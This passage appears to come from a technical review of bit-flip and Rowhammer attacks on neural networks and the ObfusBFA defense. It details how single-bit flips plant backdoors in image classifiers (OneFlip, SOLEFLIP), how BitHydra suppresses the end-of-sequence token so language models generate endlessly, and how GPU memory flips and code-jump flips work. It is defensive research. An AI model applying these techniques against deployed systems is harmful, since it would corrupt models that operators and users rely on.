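A successful proof covers every permitted flip, but only for inputs in a specified region. The victim of a one-bit attack doesn't know which picture the attacker chose, so wouldn't know which region to check. Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons on handwritten digits and aircraft collision avoidance, which are far smaller tasks than ImageNet.

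### One-bit backdoors without control of training

In 2025, Li, Meng and colleagues at George Mason University showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by flipping one bit, without having helped train the model. They presented their first attack, OneFlip, at the USENIX Security conference in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*. OneFlip targets models with 32-bit floating-point weights and requires only the knowledge and access that earlier bit-flip backdoor attacks assumed.

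A floating-point weight has the value

$$w = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\,e-127} \times (1+f)$$

where e is an 8-bit exponent and f is a fraction. The weight 0.75 has the exponent 01111110, or 126. Flipping its lowest bit gives 127 and doubles the weight to 1.5. Flipping its top bit would give about 2.5 × 10³⁸ and wreck the model. OneFlip therefore looks in the last layer for positive weights whose exponent has a 0 at the top and exactly one other 0, and flips that other 0. The result is a weight between 1 and 2, larger than nearly all the others but not enough to disturb ordinary answers.

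The attacker then uses gradient descent to design the trigger, a faint pattern that makes the neuron feeding the altered weight respond strongly. If the pattern raises the neuron's output from 0.1 to 10, the altered weight adds 15 to the target class's score. Earlier attacks such as TBT fixed the trigger before choosing the bits.

Across four datasets, an average of 99.6% of pictures with the trigger received the attacker's label, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.06%. Li and colleagues found 789 suitable weights among the 5,120 in the last layer of a ResNet-18. They also carried out the attack on real computers with DDR3 and the newer DDR4 memory. When they adapted the 2023 method to 32-bit weights for comparison, it needed more than 5,000 flips. That method was built for quantized models, so the comparison shows only that its search transfers poorly to 32-bit weights.

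Retraining the model for a few rounds reduced OneFlip's average success rate to between 1% and 13%, even when the attacker also tried neighbouring bits. Some combinations of bit and trigger still worked about 99% of the time, but an attacker without the new weights would have to find them by trial and error. Li and colleagues judge that "the practical risk remains low", because many companies keep their models confidential and sharing a machine with the victim may be difficult.

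The second attack, SOLEFLIP, does the same to quantized models, the kind that Dong and colleagues studied, and also needs no control of training. In *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, Li, Luo and Zeng (2025) report an average success rate of 98.9% and an average accuracy loss of 0.0% on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a house-number image dataset. In the supplement, they describe making the flip in real memory on two machines.

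The 2025 results show that one flip can be enough to backdoor an ordinary model. "One-bit Flip is All You Need" had argued in 2023 that an ordinary model is usually too far from a malicious version for that, which is wrong for backdoors. The model needs no preparation because a trigger can increase the flip's effect. In the earlier example, one flip added 0.64 to a weight, and an activation of 2 turned that into 1.28 points. A trigger that raised the activation to 13 would turn it into 8.32 points, enough to overturn the lead of 8 if the other scores stayed the same. Preparation still helps an attacker who can't alter the input. For an unmodified picture and an unprepared 8-bit ResNet-34, the best average in the 2023 experiments was between five and six flips.

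Newer hardware tests also cast doubt on the number of flips as a measure of difficulty. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried OneFlip on three DDR4 memory modules and found that hammering for one bit also flipped others nearby. They attacked a small ResNet whose accuracy is normally 90%. OneFlip worked well on the module with the fewest weak cells, but on the worst module its success rate was 66.7% and the model's accuracy fell to 64.2%. The comparison may be harsh on OneFlip, because Roy and colleagues used hammering settings chosen for their own rival attack.

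That attack measures in advance which bits will flip in each memory page, and places the model's weights so that all the flips together create the backdoor. On 8-bit versions of the small ResNet and VGG-16, it made 70 to 434 flips, with a success rate of about 90% or more on all three modules. An attacker who can control where the weights sit in memory may therefore not need to keep the number of flips low. Roy and colleagues did not test the 2023 attack, so it is unknown how well that attack would work if unplanned flips accompanied its single planned one.

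## From image classifiers to language models: BitHydra and ObfusBFA, 2025 and 2026

The attacks described so far make an image classifier choose a wrong label. *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes an attack that makes a language model keep writing until it reaches its length limit, whatever the user asked. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token uses some of the operator's computing time.

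Earlier attacks that raised running costs used specially written prompts. These lengthen only the attacker's own answers, and a provider that charges by the token bills him for the extra length. A bit flip in the model's weights can lengthen the answers to everyone's ordinary prompts until the operator reloads the model. The attacker again runs an ordinary program on the same machine and needs to know the model's weights, which he is likely to know mainly when they are public.

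### Suppressing one token

At each step, the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, h. To score each token j in its vocabulary, it multiplies h by that token's row of output weights, w_j. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$l_j = w_j \cdot h, \qquad P(j) = \frac{e^{l_j}}{\sum_k e^{l_k}}$$

One entry in the vocabulary is the end-of-sequence token, EOS, and the answer ends when the model picks it. Yan and colleagues therefore minimize the probability of EOS, added up over all N steps of the answers to a few sample prompts:

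$$\mathcal{L}_{EOS} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i(EOS)$$

Using only the last step, instead of the sum over the whole answer, reduced the share of test prompts that reached the limit from 98% to 2% on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

In early trials, flips anywhere in the model often produced garbled text or made the calculation break down. The attack therefore changes only the row of weights for EOS. For any two other tokens j and k,

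$$\frac{P(j)}{P(k)} = e^{\,l_j - l_k}$$

and the EOS row affects neither score, so their relative odds stay the same. Suppose an answer is complete and EOS scores 10, while the only other candidates, A and B, score 6 and 5. The model ends the answer with a probability of 97.6%. If a flip lowers the EOS score to 2, that probability falls to 1.3%, and A and B rise to 72.1% and 26.5%. A is still 2.7 times as likely as B.

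The model therefore keeps choosing plausible tokens past the point where the answer should have ended. In the published examples, one model praises Paris over and over, and another keeps adding farewells. A third lists countries past number 110, with many repeats, and a fourth makes up new questions and answers them.

Yan and colleagues call the attack generally stealthy because the text stays grammatical, with at most two errors per hundred words in the three models they checked. But a grammar check doesn't penalize repetition, and users would notice an answer that never ends. An operator who tracks response lengths would see the average on Llama3-8B rise from 260 to 2,048 tokens.

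### From 30 flips to one

In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, the attack ranked the weights in the EOS row by gradient and flipped the bits that brought them closest to the values the attacker wanted. This took 3 to 30 flips on 8-bit versions of 11 models. On every model, at least 90 of 100 test prompts then produced outputs that reached the 2,048-token limit. The search used only 4 to 12 sample prompts, which had little in common with the test prompts.

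The version of February 2026 replaces this ranking with the method of the one-bit attack. It uses ADMM with the same box and sphere constraints:

$$\min_{\hat b}\; \mathcal{L}_{EOS}(\hat b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat b \in \{0,1\}^n, \;\; \lVert \hat b - b \rVert_0 \le k$$

Here b holds the original bits of the EOS row, and k is the flip budget. Only one of the two bit vectors can change, because this attacker doesn't supply the model. Yan and colleagues credit the solver to a 2018 paper by Baoyuan Wu and Bernard Ghanem, not to the one-bit paper, although Yiming Li and Tianwei Zhang co-authored both attack papers.

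The revised attack needs one to four bit flips on ten models of 1.5 to 16 billion parameters. On Llama3-8B, a single flip makes the output reach the length limit on every test prompt. This model seems unusually fragile, because the attack still succeeded on every prompt when the researchers removed any one of the three constraints from the search. On the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, removing the box constraint cut the success rate from 99% to 61%.

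Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. A higher temperature makes an unlikely EOS token more likely to appear. At a temperature of 1.0, the share of Llama3-8B's answers that reached the limit fell to 71%, and the average answer was 1,684 tokens long, still more than six times the normal length.

Yan and colleagues tested two defenses in the first version of their paper. Fine-tuning left the attack's success rate at 98% on all three models they tried. However, they used LoRA, which normally trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so the attacked row of output weights may have stayed the same. Retraining the output weights would be a harder test of the attack.

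The other defense clips each layer's weights to their original range. It cut the attack's success rate on the DeepSeek model from 98% to 50% but made almost no difference on the other two models. These figures match the 16-bit versions of the models. Clipping would do little for 8-bit weights, because a flip can hardly take them outside that range.

### Rowhammer on graphics cards

Yan and colleagues changed the bits in software and report no flips in real memory. They wrote in the first version of their paper that the physical step "can be easily achieved with standard Rowhammer techniques". But the established techniques worked on main memory, while language models mostly run on graphics cards, which have their own memory.

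A few months later, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar's *GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first Rowhammer flips on a discrete graphics card. They tested part of an NVIDIA RTX A6000's memory, found eight flips, and used four against image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Two of the four hit the top bit of a weight's exponent. One such flip reduced the accuracy of five ImageNet models from between 57% and 80% to 0.12% or less.

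That result does not apply to BitHydra, which has to flip particular bits. Lin and colleagues could try random positions, and about eight attempts were enough, because a floating-point weight that becomes enormous wrecks a model almost wherever it is.

Three more attacks followed in spring 2026: GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach. They flip bits in the card's page tables, which record the memory each program may use. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPUBreach lets an ordinary program read and write any part of the card's memory and then take over the whole computer. GDDRHammer and GeForge work only if the computer's IOMMU, which limits the memory devices can reach, is off. It is off by default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Attackers who can write anywhere in the card's memory can overwrite the weights directly, so they are no longer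 limited by the number of bits they can flip.

In September 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues raised the number of flips by orders of magnitude in *GPUThor*. Their comparison for the RTX A6000, with error correction off, follows.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

In an 8-bit Llama3-8B, the EOS row that BitHydra targets has 4,096 one-byte weights, or 32,768 bits. As a rough estimate, if weak bits were spread evenly over the card's 48 gigabytes, GPUHammer's rate would give about 770 of them, enough to match at most 2% of the positions in that row. GPUThor's rate would give about 170 weak bits for every position. The attacker would still need a weak bit that flips in the right direction, and would have to get the row stored over it.

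NVIDIA recommends turning on error correction, which slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in the GPUHammer tests. Error correction can fix one wrong bit in 16 bytes and detect two. With it on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors on the A6000 that the card detected but could not correct, and one three-bit flip that it wrongly corrected without reporting an error.

A detected error stops every program on the card within about 10 milliseconds, so it can interrupt a language model but can't leave it running with altered weights. Only the triple flip could do that, and a search that took about a day for each of four memory banks found only one. Error correction therefore still protects weights well against direct flips, but it doesn't rule out a takeover of the machine, which Lin and colleagues achieved with both kinds of error.

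GPUThor caused bit flips on all four cards of one NVIDIA workstation generation, but on none of the HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 cards tested. HBM is the memory in data-center processors such as the A100 and H100. Yan and colleagues ran some of their experiments on the RTX A6000, so hardware where BitHydra might work exists, but nobody has yet demonstrated BitHydra using physically induced bit flips on such a card.

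### Flipping bits in the program

The program code that runs a model is also in memory. *ObfusBFA* describes FrameFlip, a 2024 attack by Shaofeng Li and colleagues on OpenBLAS, a library that multiplies matrices for many neural-network programs. FrameFlip targets a conditional jump, an instruction that sends the program down one of two paths depending on a test. On common processors, the codes for "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ in a single bit, so one flip makes the program take the wrong path every time, for every model that uses the same copy of the library.

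Developers can also compile a model into a stand-alone program that contains its layers as machine code. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* examined 16 such programs and found an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits in each. In real DDR4 memory, an average of 1.4 flips reduced a model to random guessing, even when its weights were quantized.

The attacker needs to know only the model's structure, which is often public, and not its weights. Many of the same bits are vulnerable in every program with that structure, so the attacker can compile his own models, find vulnerable bits in them and flip the same bits in the victim's model. A bit chosen this way worked about 70% of the time, compared with 2% for the baseline search.

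Defenses that protect only weights miss these attacks, which leave the weights unchanged. A signature check such as HashTAG therefore detects nothing, and binarization doesn't help because it only limits the damage from changed weights. Aegis picks a random exit for each input, but all its exits rely on the same library, so a flip in the matrix multiplication can corrupt any of them. Aegis also can't run on compiled models.

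*ObfusBFA* identifies only one earlier defense for compiled models, BitShield, which checks for abnormal gradients while the program runs. In *ObfusBFA*'s comparison, BitShield blocked 97.9% of attacks on a compiled ResNet-50 and slowed the model by 8.2%. *ObfusBFA* found no earlier defense for shared libraries.

### How ObfusBFA moves the target

Xiaobei Yan, Han Qiu and Tianwei Zhang designed ObfusBFA to protect both weights and code. An attacker plans a flip by working out how far the critical bit is from the start of the model or program. ObfusBFA inserts material that shifts everything after it without affecting the result, so the planned flip hits a different bit.

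That helps only if flipping most bits does no harm. Earlier work had shown this for weights. The designers tested it for code by reversing each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in a compiled OpenBLAS library, one at a time, while a ResNet-50 classified ImageNet pictures. Of these reversals, 99.8% did no harm, 85 lowered accuracy, and 148 made the program crash or hang.

ObfusBFA uses three kinds of filler:

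- A dummy layer multiplies its input by the identity matrix, which returns the input unchanged.
- A dummy neuron has zero weights, and the next layer ignores its output.
- In code, the filler is the processor's "no operation" instruction, which takes up one byte and does nothing.

For dummy neurons between two layers with weights W₁ and W₂ and an activation function φ, the result stays the same because

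$$\begin{bmatrix} W_2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}\, \phi\!\left(\begin{bmatrix} W_1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} x\right) = W_2\, \phi(W_1 x)$$

If a critical weight is at byte 1,000,000 and ObfusBFA adds one neuron with 512 one-byte weights before it, the critical weight moves to byte 1,000,512. A flip aimed at the old address changes whichever weight is there now.

To choose a layout, ObfusBFA first lists the vulnerable locations, which are the weights with the largest gradients and the jumps whose reversal lowers accuracy. It always inserts filler before these locations, and inserts it elsewhere with a set probability. It then searches the new layout for vulnerable locations. If any of them has the same address as one in the old layout, ObfusBFA discards the new layout and draws another.

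The model gets a new random layout each time it loads. The designers suggest repeating the whole process periodically, for example every ten minutes. Rebuilding the library takes less than a second.

ObfusBFA treats ten minutes between refreshes as short enough because Rowhammer can take hours. Newer results weaken this argument. On graphics cards, GPUThor finds a usable flip in less than a minute, and the slower hardware test of Aegis took tens to hundreds of seconds per flip, so an attack that needs just one flip could finish before the next refresh. The defense therefore depends mainly on keeping the current layout secret.

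### What the tests show

In the code tests, ObfusBFA restored full accuracy against both FrameFlip and the attack on compiled models. Attackers who knew about the defense and flipped many nearby bits caused more crashes and timeouts, but no loss of accuracy. A crash still interrupts the service, but ObfusBFA doesn't count a bit as critical if flipping it only causes a crash.

The next table shows success rates for targeted attacks on weights. The image models use CIFAR-10.

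| Attack | Model | Bits flipped | Undefended | With ObfusBFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-BFA | ResNet32 | 3 | 99.7% | 21.4% |
| TBT | ResNet32 | 147 | 76.8% | 8.1% |
| TA-LBF | ResNet32 | 10.9 on average | 100% | 1.9% |
| OneFlip | ResNet32 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| BitHydra | Qwen1.5-1.8B | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| BitHydra | Qwen1.5-4B | 12 | 100% | 0% |
| BitHydra | Llama-2-7b | 30 | 97.1% | 0% |

The 21.4% for T-BFA is the highest success rate remaining in these tests. The model's normal accuracy is only 84%, so some of those errors may be ordinary confusion between classes. *ObfusBFA* doesn't report how often the undamaged model makes the same mistake.

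ObfusBFA's tests against BitHydra use the same numbers of flips as BitHydra's first version and don't cover the revised attack. In language models, ObfusBFA adds dummy neurons only to certain inner layers, while BitHydra changes the output layer. The protection therefore depends on the weights being stored next to each other in memory, so that dummy neurons in earlier layers shift the output layer's location. If the software keeps the output layer in a separate block, the EOS row stays at the same place within that block, and an attacker who can find the block may still be able to target the row.

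In the adaptive test on weights, the attacker also flips bits up to 11 positions on either side of each original target. This raised T-BFA's success rate on ResNet34 from 10.4% under the ordinary attack to 22.9%, but most other rates stayed below 10%. The test is mild because a single dummy neuron can move a weight by hundreds of positions, and a stronger attacker would try to discover the new layout.

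*ObfusBFA* assumes that the attacker knows how the defense works, but not its random numbers or the transformed model. It argues that traces such as timing are too coarse to reveal single bits, and reports that a reproduced extraction attack recovered only 0.7% of the information about bit locations. However, an attacker who could read the GPU's memory, as GPUBreach allows, would see the layout directly. *ObfusBFA* excludes attackers with full system privileges, since they could change the weights without Rowhammer.

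ObfusBFA has no proven limit on how often an attack can succeed. The paper says that deriving one would require a complete account of hardware faults and memory behaviour, and describes its adaptive tests as "a strong empirical upper bound" on the risk. Tests can't provide an upper bound, because a better attack than those tried could succeed more often.

### The comparison with Aegis

*ObfusBFA* also compares its defense with Aegis on ResNet32 and CIFAR-10. It reports that TBT's attack success rate is 19.9% against Aegis and 8.1% against ObfusBFA, while TA-LBF's is 6.3% against Aegis and 1.9% against ObfusBFA. It also reports that Aegis lowers accuracy by 1.26 points, while ObfusBFA leaves it practically unchanged.

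The Aegis success rates are the same as in the 2023 paper, where the attacker could flip at most 50 bits and had not adapted to the defense. The ObfusBFA test used a different base model and 147 flips for TBT. The extra flips should, if anything, have helped the attacker, so this mismatch doesn't show that the comparison favours ObfusBFA. But because the test conditions differed, the difference between 19.9% and 8.1% can't measure how much better one defense is.

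The adaptive results are even harder to compare, because the attempt to get around ObfusBFA was much weaker than the one against Aegis. Against Aegis, the attacker redesigned TBT and TA-LBF to target every exit, and succeeded 31.1% and 60.8% of the time. Against ObfusBFA, the attacker only widened the area hit, with success rates of about 8% and 0.5% to 2%.

ObfusBFA has clearer advantages over Aegis in scope and overhead, since it protects code as well as weights and needs no training. It made inference 6.6% slower on a small image model. Aegis makes models faster, but its extra classifiers tripled the size of ResNet32. Aegis also picks new exits at random for every input, whereas ObfusBFA keeps the same layout until the next refresh, so an attacker who learns the layout can use it for all inputs until then.

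The ObfusBFA paper does not test the defense against the 2023 attack that uses a prepared model. The defense should work against it if the victim adds the filler after receiving the model, because the attacker's planned flip would then miss its target. If the attacker supplied a model with the filler already in place and the victim never changed the layout, the attacker would know exactly where the target bit was.
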